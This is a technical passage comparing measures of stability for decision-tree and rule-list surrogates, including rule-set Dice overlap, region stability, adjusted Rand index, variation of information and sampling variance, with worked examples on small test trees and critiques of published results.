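The Dice coefficient of two rule sets is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no rule in common. A and B share the rule for class 1, because the order of conditions in a rule doesn't matter. Each has three rules, so their coefficient is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 1/3. E has four rules, two of which are also in A, so A and E score 4/7. A and F share two of their three rules and score 2/3. A and D score 0, since every rule in A uses x1 and every rule in D uses x3. A and C also score 0 if thresholds must match exactly.

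The lymphography trees have 8 and 13 leaves and at most one rule in common, so their coefficient is no higher than 2/21, or 0.10. By comparison, the Jaccard index for their features was 0.5.

The score for F depends on whether the output counts as part of the rule. Bénard and colleagues compare rule sets by their rules' conditions alone, so A and F would score 1, although they disagree on half of all inputs. For surrogates, it seems better to include the output, at least when the outputs are classes.

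### What counts as the same rule

Exact matching is very strict. Bénard and colleagues point out that two trees fitted to independent samples of continuous features almost never have exactly the same threshold, so an ordinary tree-growing program would almost always score 0.

Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, used an even stricter test, which requires a program to return an identical rule set every time it runs on the same network with a new seed. Their own program passed, but ECLAIRE, an earlier program that relies on decision trees, did not. Because they kept the data fixed, any program without random steps would pass, however much its rules depend on the sample. When they also changed the data split and retrained the network, even the number of rules varied, with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.8 on one artificial task. An all-or-nothing test is also harder to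 pass with long rule sets, and on data from a gamma-ray telescope ECLAIRE produced 392 rules on average, while the two versions of the new program produced five and seven.

With a tolerance like Dwyer and Holte's, rules can match if their thresholds are close. If the tolerance is a tenth of the feature's range, all three rules of A and C match, and their coefficient rises from 0 to 1. However, a threshold of 0.58 then matches both 0.50 and 0.66, which don't match each other. Because one rule may match several in the other set, one has to pair the rules to avoid counting any of them twice.

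Margot and Luta use quantiles instead. They divide each feature into bins with equal numbers of cases and replace each threshold with the number of its bin. They do this only after fitting, so the models stay the same. This removes the ambiguity, but two thresholds on either side of a bin edge count as different however close they are. With ten bins, two thresholds that are half a bin apart have an even chance of landing in the same one. For A and C, the result depends on how the program treats bin edges, because 0.55 is in the sixth bin and 0.5 is on the edge between the fifth and sixth. A and C score 1 if the program assigns 0.5 to the sixth bin and 0 if it assigns it to the fifth.

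Partial credit avoids this all-or-nothing choice. One option is to count the conditions that two rules share. For example, the second rules of A and D both require x2 ≤ 0.5, so they could receive half credit. Another option is to compare the inputs that the rules cover. Margot and Luta suggest this because rules with different conditions can apply to exactly the same inputs when features are duplicates of each other.

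To compare the coverage of a rule from set A and a rule from set B, one can divide the share of inputs that satisfy both rules by the share that satisfy at least one, and count the overlap as 0 if the rules' outputs differ. For example, if A's rule x1 ≤ 0.5 covers half of the inputs, and B's rule x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 has the same output and covers half of those, the overlap is 0.5. One then finds the one-to-one pairing of rules with the largest total overlap and uses that total in place of the number of shared rules.

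The table compares the three versions, with x1, x2 and x3 independent.

| Compared with A | Exact thresholds | Tolerance of a tenth | Covered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| E | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| F | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Comparing covered inputs puts C closest to A, which seems right, but B and F still get the same score. The scores also depend on the reference distribution. D would score 1 on the original data, where x3 equals x1.

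### Why coarse rounding raises the score

Suppose a program always builds a tree with A's shape and features but chooses both thresholds at random. Two refits have their x1 thresholds in the same one of q equal bins with probability 1/q, and then their first rules match. The other two rules also need the x2 thresholds to be in the same bin, so each matches with probability 1/q². The expected coefficient is

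(1/q + 2/q²) / 3

The overlap is 0.04 with ten bins, 0.33 with two and 1 with one. The program is equally erratic in all three cases, so the overlap differs only because the definition of a match has changed.

Such effects may help to explain some very high published scores. Margot and Luta fitted regression trees with up to 20 leaves to two separate halves of the training data. The rounded rules scored 1.0 on three of six data sets, and the lowest score was 0.63. Trees of this size are unlikely to have been so stable. The comparison also very likely ignored the predicted values, since two samples would almost never give exactly the same average at a leaf.

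Unlike rounding after fitting, rounding before fitting restricts the model itself. Bénard and colleagues allow SIRUS to split only at ten-quantiles, the values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. This can make the fitting steadier, and any harm shows up as lower accuracy. When they restricted a random forest in this way on a spam data set, its AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. When they allowed it to split only at medians, the AUC fell to 0.86. Rounding after fitting doesn't change the model's accuracy, so users can't tell from that whether the bins are too coarse. Reporting the overlap score for several bin sizes is a simple precaution.

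### SIRUS and its competitors

Bénard and colleagues measured stability with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each data set into ten parts and fitted each method ten times, leaving out a different part each time. They then averaged the proportion of shared rules over all 45 pairs of fits, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

SIRUS was compared with nine other methods, five of which are in the table, including CART trees and RIPPER. BRL (Bayesian Rule Lists) builds an ordered list of rules from frequent patterns in the data. RuleFit and node harvest take rules from many trees and give each rule a weight. The first column gives the average score over 19 data sets, or 18 for BRL.

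| Method | Average | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Sonar | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| BRL | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| CART | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Node harvest | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| RIPPER | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| RuleFit | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

SIRUS had the highest average stability, although BRL was more stable on seven data sets. CART had a perfect stability score of 1 on a data set about votes, where its trees averaged only two rules.

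For the stability comparison, Bénard and colleagues cut every continuous feature at its deciles before fitting any method. Without this step, the competing methods that choose their own thresholds would have had stability scores close to 0. Using the same cut points makes the comparison fairer and suggests that SIRUS is more stable mainly because of how it selects rules. But they measured accuracy and size without this step wherever a method could handle continuous features, so CART's stability and accuracy scores often describe different trees.

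The folds are also a mild test because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, or about 89% of their cases, whereas a surrogate's refit can use an entirely new sample. The scores would probably be lower for independent samples of the same size.

The random seed can change the rules even when the data stay the same. Bénard and colleagues ran RuleFit and node harvest twice on one semiconductor manufacturing data set, and each method produced quite different lists in its two runs. SIRUS produced the same six rules both times, because it adds trees until two runs on the same data would share about 95% of their rules. Its stability across the ten folds was only 0.72 on this data set, so most of the remaining variation came from the sample.

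Bénard and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the stability of SIRUS approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is encouraging for surrogates, which can be fitted to very large samples. Ties like the one between A and B matter less for SIRUS. If x1 and x2 are equally good at the root, each would be the first split in about half of the forest's trees, and SIRUS could keep rules about both.

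### MOSS and the choice of coefficient

SIRUS selects rules for how often they recur, and this can cost accuracy. Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, present a program that chooses rules from a random forest by balancing how often they occur against how well they fit the data. They tested it on 30 data sets with numerical outcomes, using ten-fold cross-validation and aiming for 15 rules per method. The measure of stability is the average coefficient over all pairs of fits. For T fits with rule sets R₁ to R_T, it is

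2 / (T(T − 1)) × Σ Dice(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

(The paper prints the first factor upside down.) The ranks below show each method's average position among seven methods, three of which are MOSS with different settings. Of those three, the table includes only the one that puts the most weight on stability. FIRE and GLRM are other rule-fitting programs.

| Method | Average stability | Stability rank | Accuracy rank |
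|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.64 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| MOSS | 0.56 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| RuleFit | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| GLRM | 0.33 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| FIRE | 0.29 | 5.9 | 3.1 |

With 15 rules in each set, a score of 0.64 means that two fits share between nine and ten rules, and 0.56 means between eight and nine. Liu and Mazumder consider SIRUS and MOSS functionally identical in stability on 24 of the 30 data sets, because their scores there are within one standard error of each other. On those 24 data sets, R², the share of variance that the rules explain, was on average 10% higher for MOSS. SIRUS had the higher stability score on 28 of the 30 data sets, so it seems slightly more stable, but the higher R² may well be worth that difference.

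Liu and Mazumder also report that MOSS is on average 190% more stable than FIRE. This figure is the average of the percentage increases on each data set, and a few data sets where FIRE scored close to 0 inflate it. On crime data, for instance, FIRE scored 0.03 and MOSS scored 0.43. MOSS's average score in the table is about twice FIRE's.

An appendix repeats the ranking with three other measures. The Jaccard index is applied to rules instead of features. The Ochiai coefficient divides the number of shared rules by the square root of |R| × |S|, and POG divides that number by the size of the first set. For A and E, the three values are 0.40, 0.58 and 0.67, and POG falls to 0.50 if E is the first set. The average ranks hardly change, with SIRUS moving from 1.3 to 1.4 and MOSS from 2.3 to between 2.4 and 2.5.

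Liu and Mazumder conclude that the results don't depend on the choice of measure. But all four measures start from the same count of shared rules. Dice, Ochiai and POG are identical when the two rule sets have the same size, and for any single pair the Jaccard index equals Dice / (2 − Dice). The appendix therefore doesn't test whether another definition of a shared rule, such as a wider tolerance, would change the ranking.

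A high average overlap doesn't guarantee that any rule appears in every fit. Suppose ten refits each contain nine of the same ten rules, and each lacks a different one. Any two refits share eight rules, so the average is 0.89, yet no rule is in all ten. In a case study of seabirds' position in the food chain, Liu and Mazumder report the number of rules that recur in every analysis, a measure that is easier to interpret than the average. MOSS found five such rules and FIRE found none, with almost the same accuracy (R² of 0.57 and 0.59).

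### Narrower rules, rule order and rare rules

E's two narrower rules lower the coefficient to 4/7, below the 2/3 for F, although they change no predictions. If a refit divided each of A's three rules in half, no rule would match, and the coefficient would be 0 even though both trees compute the same function. Comparing the inputs that the rules cover would raise the score only to 0.33, since each old rule overlaps by half with one of the new ones.

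Long rules are also less likely to match, because every condition must agree. If each condition has an independent 90% chance of matching, a rule with four conditions matches 66% of the time. SIRUS rarely keeps rules with three conditions. For 100 features with ten quantiles each, Bénard and colleagues count about a thousand possible rules with one condition and ten billion with three. A stable set of short rules may therefore leave out interactions that the network uses.

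The coefficient also ignores the order of the rules, which can change the outputs of a rule list. Consider this list:

1. If x1 ≤ 0.5, class 0.
2. Otherwise, if x2 > 0.5, class 1.
3. Otherwise, class 0.

It computes the same function as A. Swapping the first two rules gives class 1 whenever x2 is above 0.5, which changes the output for a quarter of inputs. The coefficient is still 1 because the two lists contain the same rules. BRL produces lists whose output depends on rule order, so its scores in the SIRUS comparison may overstate how stable its explanations are.

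One remedy is to replace each "otherwise" with the conditions it stands for. The second rule of the original list becomes "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, class 1", and the whole list becomes A's three rules. When the swapped list is rewritten the same way, it shares only one rule with A, and the coefficient falls to 1/3. This gets cumbersome when rules have several conditions, because an input can fail such a rule in several ways.

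Rank-biased overlap takes the order into account directly. Hemker and colleagues use it to compare rankings of features, but it can also compare rule lists. At each depth d, one calculates A_d, the share of the first d items that both lists have in common, and then takes the weighted sum

(1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

where p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. Swapping the first two rules makes A_1 equal to 0 and leaves every later A_d at 1, so the result is p. With p = 0.9, the two lists score 0.9. However, the score would be the same if one swapped two rules that never apply to the same input, although that changes no outputs.

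The coefficient also gives a rare rule the same weight as one that covers half of the inputs. F changes the output of A's first rule, and the two trees give different outputs on 50% of inputs. If the threshold on x1 were 0.01 in both trees, the same change would affect only 1% of inputs, but the coefficient would still be 2/3. Weighting each rule by the share of inputs it covers would distinguish the two cases.

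## Similarity of the regions a tree cuts out

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, one for each leaf, and comparing regions measures how similar two trees' groups are. Unlike a plain count of shared rules, this comparison weights each leaf by the inputs that reach it.

### Leaves with the same tests

Dwyer and Holte proposed region stability as a compromise between comparing outputs and comparing whole trees. It is the probability that the leaves a random input reaches in the two trees have the same tests, in any order, and the same class. One estimates it by running a set of inputs through both trees and calculating the fraction that match. If 5 out of 100 patients reach the only leaf that the two lymphography trees have in common, the estimated region stability is 0.05.

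A and B share only the rule for class 1, which covers a quarter of the inputs, so their region stability is 0.25. A and E share two rules that each cover a quarter, so theirs is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for A and F, because the leaf whose class changed receives half of the inputs. Any input that counts towards region stability gets the same output from both trees, so region stability can't exceed agreement. It can be much lower, as for A and B, whose agreement is 1.

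Region stability can also differ between methods that are equally accurate. Dwyer and Holte compared several ways of choosing which cases to label, and measured how much the tree at each stage resembled the final one. On a data set of chess endgames, two of the methods had the same average error rate, 0.7%, but their average region stability was 0.95 and 0.64.

Region stability is very sensitive to thresholds. Dwyer's thesis gives a value of 0 for the two glass trees, although their first four tests are almost the same. Dwyer and Holte therefore apply their tolerance for thresholds to each leaf's lower and upper limits. If a leaf has no limit on one side, they use the end of the range.

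With a tolerance of 10%, the region stability of A and C rises from 0 to 0.95. It doesn't reach 1 because inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 0.55 still go to different leaves. Dwyer tried tolerances of up to 15%. At 15%, the lower and upper limits can each differ by that much, so the widths of two matching regions can differ by up to 30% of the feature's range, which seems too loose for most purposes.

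### Leaves with the same inputs

Wang and colleagues also define region stability, but they compare the sets of inputs at the leaves instead of the tests, because quite different tests can pick out the same cases. Their measure is the share of inputs whose leaf in one tree holds exactly the same inputs as some leaf in the other. A and D score 0 if we compare tests, but 1 if we compare inputs on the original data, where x1 and x3 are equal.

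Their definition doesn't mention the class. In their setting it doesn't need to, because they give each region the majority label of all the cases in the data set that fall in it, so identical regions always have the same class. In refitted trees, identical regions can have different classes, because each tree labels its leaves from its own sample. For example, A and F would score 1 although they disagree on half of all inputs.

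Requiring identical sets also makes the score depend on the number of inputs used. A and C score 1 if no input has x1 between 0.5 and 0.55. The chance of this is 60% with ten random inputs and 0.6% with 100. Once that strip contains at least one input with low x2 and one with high x2, no leaf in A holds the same inputs as a leaf in C, and the score is 0. A larger sample should give a better estimate, but here it makes two similar trees look completely different.

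### Counting pairs of inputs

The Rand index, from 1971, is a measure for comparing clusterings that doesn't require exact matches. Applied to two trees, it is the share of all pairs of inputs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves.

For A and B, one can calculate it from the four quadrants of the square, each of which holds a quarter of the inputs. Two random inputs can fall in them as follows:

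- Both are in the same quadrant, with probability 1/4. Both trees keep them together.
- One is in the lower left quadrant and the other in the upper left, with probability 1/8. A keeps them together and B separates them.
- One is in the lower left quadrant and the other in the lower right, with probability 1/8. B keeps them together and A separates them.
- They are in any other two quadrants, with probability 1/2. Both trees separate them.

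The Rand index is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75.

As with agreement, some of this is due to chance. Each tree has leaves that receive 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 of the inputs, so it keeps a random pair together with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. Two unrelated trees with these leaf sizes would both keep a pair together with probability 0.375² and both separate it with probability 0.625², which adds up to 0.531. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this in the same way as kappa:

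(0.75 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.47

The correction for chance matters more for larger trees, because most pairs of data points fall in different leaves in both trees even when the trees are unrelated. Two unrelated trees with 16 equal leaves each have a Rand index of 0.88 and an adjusted index of 0. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) uses the adjusted index to check whether a tree for estimating causal effects forms the same groups on different subsamples.

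The adjusted index depends on how chance is defined. The usual correction keeps the number and sizes of the groups fixed and shuffles the inputs between them. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) derives two alternatives, one that fixes only the number of groups and one that allows every possible grouping, and shows that the choice of correction can greatly change which clusterings look most alike.

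Fixing only the number of groups would lower the value for A and B slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 in a large sample. Allowing every possible grouping would push it far below zero. With 1,000 inputs, a typical random grouping has nearly 200 groups, and two such groupings separate almost every pair of inputs, which makes them a poor baseline for trees with three leaves. The usual correction seems a sensible default for refits, although shuffling also creates groups that no tree could form. If all the features are independent, this correction gives exactly 0 to two trees that split on different features.

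A smaller problem is that the usual formula is generally biased when the inputs are a random sample, as *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) proves. The exception is when the two groupings are independent, which is unlikely for refits of the same network. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, so it should rarely matter for surrogates. As with agreement, one can also avoid sampling if the feature distribution is known.

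### Measuring the difference in bits

Variation of information compares groupings by their entropy, the average amount of information needed to identify an input's group. If p is the share of inputs in each group, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p bits. For A, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A also makes 1.5 tests on average, since half of the inputs need one test and the other half need two.

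*Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015), which credits the measure to Meilă, gives the formula

VI(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − 2 × I(A, B)

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing an input's leaf in one tree reduces the uncertainty about its leaf in the other. It equals H(A) + H(B) minus the entropy of the two leaves taken together. For A and B, the two leaves together identify the quadrant, which takes 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The variation of information is then 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 1 bit.

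To interpret the result, suppose someone knows an input's leaf in A and wants to know its leaf in B. If the input is in the left half of the square, they still need to find out whether x2 is low or high, which takes 1 bit. If it is in the right half, they already know its leaf in B. This averages half a bit, and going from B to A takes another half bit on average.

Variation of information is a true distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, which the path-matching distance can violate. E's four regions are the overlaps between A's regions and B's, so E lies exactly between A and B, half a bit from each.

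However, it has no fixed maximum and can reach log₂ N bits with N inputs. Two unrelated trees with four equal leaves each are 4 bits apart, and with 16 equal leaves each they are 8 bits apart. Dividing by the joint entropy of the two leaf assignments gives a value between 0 and 1, which allows comparison across trees of different sizes. For A and B, this value is 1/2.

### Small regions

A region with 1% of the inputs contains about 0.01% of the pairs, so it has almost no influence on the Rand index. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, propose an index that gives every region equal weight. They fit a flexible model that predicts how much each person benefits from a treatment, then fit a surrogate tree to its predictions to find groups of patients who respond differently.

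For each region of either tree, their index takes all the pairs that include an input from that region. Among the pairs that at least one tree keeps together, it calculates the share that both trees keep together. It then averages these shares. For A and B, the shares are 0.4 for each tree's large region, 0.5 for each quarter that the other tree merges into its large region, and 1 for the region they have in common, which gives an average of 0.63.

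The two indices differ more when the regions vary greatly in size. Suppose two trees both split x1 at 0.5 and then separate a small part of the high half. One tree separates the inputs with x2 above 0.98, and the other separates those with x3 above 0.98, so each small region holds 1% of all inputs. If the features are independent, the adjusted Rand index is 0.96, but Huang and colleagues' index is 0.65. The lower figure is more useful to someone who fitted the tree to find a rare group, such as patients whom a drug harms. Someone who only wants the broad divisions may prefer the adjusted Rand index.

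Huang and colleagues compare only trees with the same number of regions, which they obtain by growing every tree to the same depth without pruning. They use the index to choose the candidate model whose trees are most similar across bootstrap samples. In their simulations, models with more stable trees often estimated the groups more accurately. They warn that a consistently wrong model may also produce stable trees.

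### Region compatibility

Wang and colleagues wanted to give partial credit for regions that overlap without matching. Bertsimas and Digalakis do this by comparing the limits on each path, while Wang and colleagues compare the inputs that the regions contain. Their measure, region compatibility, is a distance despite its name, so a lower value means the trees are more alike.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in region i of the first tree and qⱼ the share in region j of the second. Let Jᵢⱼ be the Jaccard index of the two regions, applied to their inputs. The distance is then the square root of

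Σ pᵢ² + Σ qⱼ² − 2 × Σ pᵢ qⱼ Jᵢⱼ

where the last sum runs over every pair of regions. Regions that occur in both trees add nothing to the total. The more the remaining regions overlap, the more the last term reduces the distance.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the measure with twelve numbered cases, which four trees divide as follows. The arrow points to the class.

| Tree | Regions | Same class as in tree 1 | Distance from tree 1 |
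|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 → 0; 4, 5, 6 → 1; 7 to 12 → 1 | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 → 0; 4, 7, 8, 12 → 1; 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 → 1 | 12 of 12 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 → 0; 3, 11, 12 → 0; 5 to 10 → 1 | 9 of 12 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7 → 0; 3, 5, 6 → 0; 4 and 8 to 12 → 1 | 9 of 12 | 0.425 |

(The paper prints 0.449 for tree 2 because it rounds the shares first. It also prints an agreement of 8 out of 12 for tree 4, but by its own labels trees 1 and 4 differ only on cases 5, 6 and 7.)

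Trees 1 and 2 share the region with cases 1, 2 and 3, so it cancels out. The other regions hold 3/12 and 6/12 of the cases in tree 1, and 4/12 and 5/12 in tree 2. The squares of these shares add up to 0.597. The Jaccard indices of the four pairs of regions are 1/6, 1/3, 3/7 and 3/8, which makes the last term 0.396. The distance is the square root of 0.597 − 0.396, or 0.448.

Tree 4 is closer to tree 1 than tree 2 is, although it gives three cases a different class and has no region in common with tree 1. Tree 2 gives every case the same class as tree 1 and shares one region with it. Tree 4 is closer because it keeps together five of the six cases in tree 1's largest region, while tree 2 splits them three and three. The adjusted Rand index gives the same order, with 0.37 for tree 4 and 0.28 for tree 2, so the result doesn't depend on one formula.

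Whether tree 4 is more similar depends on the purpose of the comparison. Trees 1 and 2 both assign class 1 to all the cases that tree 2 regroups. Merging leaves with the same class would make these two trees identical, so their whole distance comes from a boundary that doesn't affect any output.

### Translating a distance into reshuffling

A distance of 0.448 means little by itself, so Wang and colleagues compare it with the effect of random swaps. They start with one tree's regions, swap the places of two randomly chosen cases, and repeat this many times, recording how the distance from the original grows with the number of swaps. They then look up how many swaps would produce the same distance as the one between two real trees.

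They applied this to 20 standard data sets, using CART to grow 30 trees on each, with every tree grown from a random 70% of the cases. After heavy reshuffling, the distance levelled off at between 0.30 and 0.65, depending on the data set. A distance of 0.3 can therefore mean that almost nothing of the original grouping is left on one data set, but that much of it has survived on another. This is a good reason to report the equivalent amount of reshuffling alongside the distance.

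Trees fitted to the iris data are very stable by this standard. Among all 435 pairs of trees, the largest distance corresponded to fewer than six swaps (4% of the 150 cases), so fewer than 12 flowers would change places.

The translation works less well when trees have different numbers of leaves, because swapping keeps the size of every region fixed. In a large sample, the distance of 0.24 between A and C corresponds to swaps equal to about 5% of the number of inputs. The distance of 0.35 between A and E corresponds to about 12%, although E only divides one of A's regions in two. Taking the square root also makes small changes look large. If the threshold in C had moved only a fifth as far, to 0.51 instead of 0.55, the distance would still be 0.11.

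Wang and colleagues also compared CART with C4.5 and CTREE, a method that chooses splits by statistical tests. With 70% of the cases used for training, CART had the best average rank on four of the eight data sets they report, and C4.5 and CTREE each had the best on two. On the glass data, CART was the most stable method when trained on 50% of the cases, and CTREE was the most stable when trained on 90%.

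The average distance generally fell as the training share rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that more data makes trees more stable. That is probably true, but their experiment exaggerates the effect because larger samples overlap more. Two random samples of 90% of the data share about 90% of their cases, while two samples of 50% share only about half.

### Same groups, different explanations

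The table compares A with the other test trees, using exact thresholds and a large number of inputs. D appears twice, once on the original data and once with all features independent.

| Compared with A | Region stability (tests) | Region stability (inputs) | Adjusted Rand | Variation of information (bits) | Region compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.46 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
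| D, original data | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, independent features | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| F | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only Dwyer and Holte's version of region stability distinguishes F from A. The other measures ignore the outputs at the leaves, so two trees that give opposite classes to every input could still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues leave the matching of regions by class to future work. Until someone develops such a measure, the simplest option is to report agreement as well. An adjusted Rand index of 1 with an agreement of 0.5, as for A and F, means that the refits divide the inputs in the same way but give different outputs. An index of 0.47 with an agreement of 1 means that the refits give the same outputs even though they divide the inputs differently.

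Unless they compare the tests, these measures can also give a perfect score to two trees that use different features. On the original data, A and D form identical groups, one using x1 and the other x3. Region stability by tests gives 0 for A and D, but with exact thresholds it also gives 0 for A and C. With a tolerance of 10%, C scores 0.95 against A, while D still scores 0.

Changing the reference distribution can affect the grouping measures more than it affects agreement. When the features become independent, the agreement between A and D falls from 1 to 0.75, but their adjusted Rand index falls from 1 to 0.07. Both trees give class 0 to most inputs, so many inputs move to a different leaf without changing class.

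The distribution of inputs affects the adjusted Rand index even for A and B, which agree on every possible input. If x1 and x2 are both high for 40% of inputs and both low for another 40%, with the rest divided equally between the other two quadrants, the index rises from 0.47 to 0.67. The trees have not changed, but fewer inputs now fall in the two quadrants that A and B group differently, where only one feature is high.

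## Running the refits and averaging the comparisons

A single pair of refits can be unusually alike or unusually different, so its score reveals little about the fitting procedure. The more useful quantity is the average over all the pairs that the procedure could produce. If s is any of the similarity measures above, and f and f′ are two refits, this average is the expected similarity

E[s(f, f′)]

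Turney's stability is this quantity when s is agreement. It is defined only once we specify what changes between the two refits and what stays fixed, such as the network, the number of inputs and the maximum size of the tree.

### What changes between two refits

For a surrogate, the most natural way to vary the data between refits is to draw new inputs and label them with the same network. This shows whether someone who repeated the analysis independently would get a similar tree. Zhou and colleagues call this variation Monte Carlo variability, and larger samples reduce it. Retraining the network adds variation that larger samples of inputs don't reduce, so it should be reported separately.

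Bootstrap samples are useful when nobody can generate realistic new inputs, as may be the case with medical scans. Removing one input shows how much the tree depends on individual inputs. Changing only the seed shows the effect of the program's random steps.

These changes can give very different results for the same procedure. Suppose the network outputs class 1 when x1 and x2 are both above 0.5, and the program can cut only at 0.5 and uses x1 in an exact tie. The program produces tree B if more inputs in the sample have only x1 high than only x2 high, and tree A otherwise. Each group makes up about a quarter of the inputs, so chance determines which is larger. The table shows how often two refits with 1,000 inputs would give the same tree.

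| Change | Same tree |
|---|---|
| New seed, same inputs | 100% |
| One input removed | 99% |
| A random 10% of inputs removed | 90% |
| Two training sets from ten-fold cross-validation | 85% |
| Two bootstrap samples of the same inputs | 67% |
| Two fresh samples | 50% |

If two large samples of equal size share a fraction r of their inputs, the chance of getting the same tree is about 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share 8/9 of their inputs, which gives 85%. For two bootstrap samples, the chance is the same as for two samples that share half of their inputs. The chance exceeds 50% only because the shared inputs tend to favour the same tree in both refits.

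Drawing more inputs would not raise the 50%, because x1 and x2 are exactly tied. Lu and Lee (2025) call this split oscillation in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*. They expect it to be rare in practice and consider it harmless, since either split is reasonable. That argument holds for A and B, but it is less convincing for A and D if x1 and x3 are equal in the sample and the network uses only x1. Lu and Lee draw their inputs uniformly, which would break the tie between x1 and x3.

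### Average sensitivity

Hara and Yoshida (2023), in *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning*, study what happens when one example is removed. Let L be a sample of n examples, and L₋ᵢ the same sample without example i. The average sensitivity of a fitting procedure is

(1/n) × Σ d(fit(L), fit(L₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all n examples and d is a distance between trees. To calculate d, one starts at the two roots and follows both trees down for as long as their tests match. The distance is the number of nodes, counted in both trees, that lie outside this common part. Tree A is at distance 10 from B, C and D, because their roots differ and each tree has five nodes. It is at distance 4 from E and 2 from F.

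Hara and Yoshida consider it an advantage that equivalent trees can be far apart, because verifying that two differently structured trees are equivalent is hard. This is reasonable for someone comparing two printed trees, but a program can check equivalence quickly, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's test does.

In the example with 1,000 inputs, removing one changes the tree about 0.9% of the time, and the new tree is then 10 nodes from the original. The average sensitivity is therefore about 0.09 nodes, even though trees fitted to two fresh samples are 5 nodes apart on average. A low average sensitivity is weak evidence that an independent refit would look similar, but a high one is stronger evidence that it would differ. In Dwyer's lymphography experiment, adding a single patient usually changed the tree, so a fresh sample of patients would be unlikely to reproduce it.

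A program that makes random choices may produce different trees even from identical data. Hara and Yoshida isolate the effect of the data by giving the program the same random numbers before and after the removal. For example, if a program ignores its data and tosses a coin to choose between A and B, its average sensitivity is 0 with shared random numbers, but the expected distance is 5 with independent ones.

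In one experiment, Hara and Yoshida took 436 cases of breast-cancer data, removed a random 10%, grew a tree, and repeated this 100 times with different removals. An ordinary greedy program produced its most common tree 10 times and the next two 6 times each. Their own program, which chooses each split at random but gives better splits much higher probabilities, produced its most common tree 72 times and the next two 12 and 2 times.

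Sharing random numbers accounts for part of this improvement. When two splits are almost equally good, the new program chooses each about half the time, but it usually repeats its choice when given the same random numbers. With a new seed, it might well produce a different tree. The 72 therefore measures robustness to missing data, not the chance that an independent analyst would find the same tree. These trees were also fitted directly to data, without a network.

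### Many pairs from a few refits

With T refits, there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Rayegan and colleagues ran each of their settings 20 times, which allows 190 pairs per setting. Each refit belongs to 19 of those pairs, so a single unusual tree can lower 19 scores. The scores are therefore not independent, and treating them as independent can make the average look far more precise than it is.

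Suppose a procedure produces A 80% of the time and D otherwise, and a pair scores 1 if the trees are the same and 0 if they differ. The expected similarity is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the 190 scores were independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.034. The correct variance is

2 / (T(T − 1)) × [v + 2(T − 2)c]

where v is the variance of one pair's score and c is the covariance between two pairs that share a refit. Here v is 0.218 and c is 0.058, so the standard error is 0.11, more than three times as large.

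The jackknife can estimate the standard error by leaving out one refit with all its pairs, recalculating the average, and repeating this for every refit. The squared standard error is (T − 1)/T times the sum of the squared differences between these T averages and their mean. Another option is to resample the refits with replacement and drop any pair made up of a refit and its own copy, because such pairs always match perfectly.

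The same caution applies to explanations of single predictions. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) repeatedly fits a simple model around one input and represents each fit as a vector of coefficients or weights. Its stability score is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors. This score also ignores the size of the effects, since a vector and its double have a cosine similarity of 1.

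Turney compares only the two models fitted in the same repetition, so no model belongs to more than one pair. With m repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimated stability is at most

0.5 / √m

It takes 100 repetitions, and therefore 200 fitted trees, to guarantee a standard deviation of 0.05 or less. For 0.01, it takes 2,500 repetitions.

The proof treats the repetitions as independent, but Turney's procedure splits the same data set each time. The bound then covers the randomness of the splits but not the chance that the whole data set is unusual. With a surrogate, each repetition can use two fresh samples, so the bound applies in full. It also applies to the average over all pairs, with m equal to T/2, because averaging over every pair can't give a larger variance than dividing the refits into separate pairs. For 20 refits the bound is 0.16, and the actual value in the example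 is 0.11.

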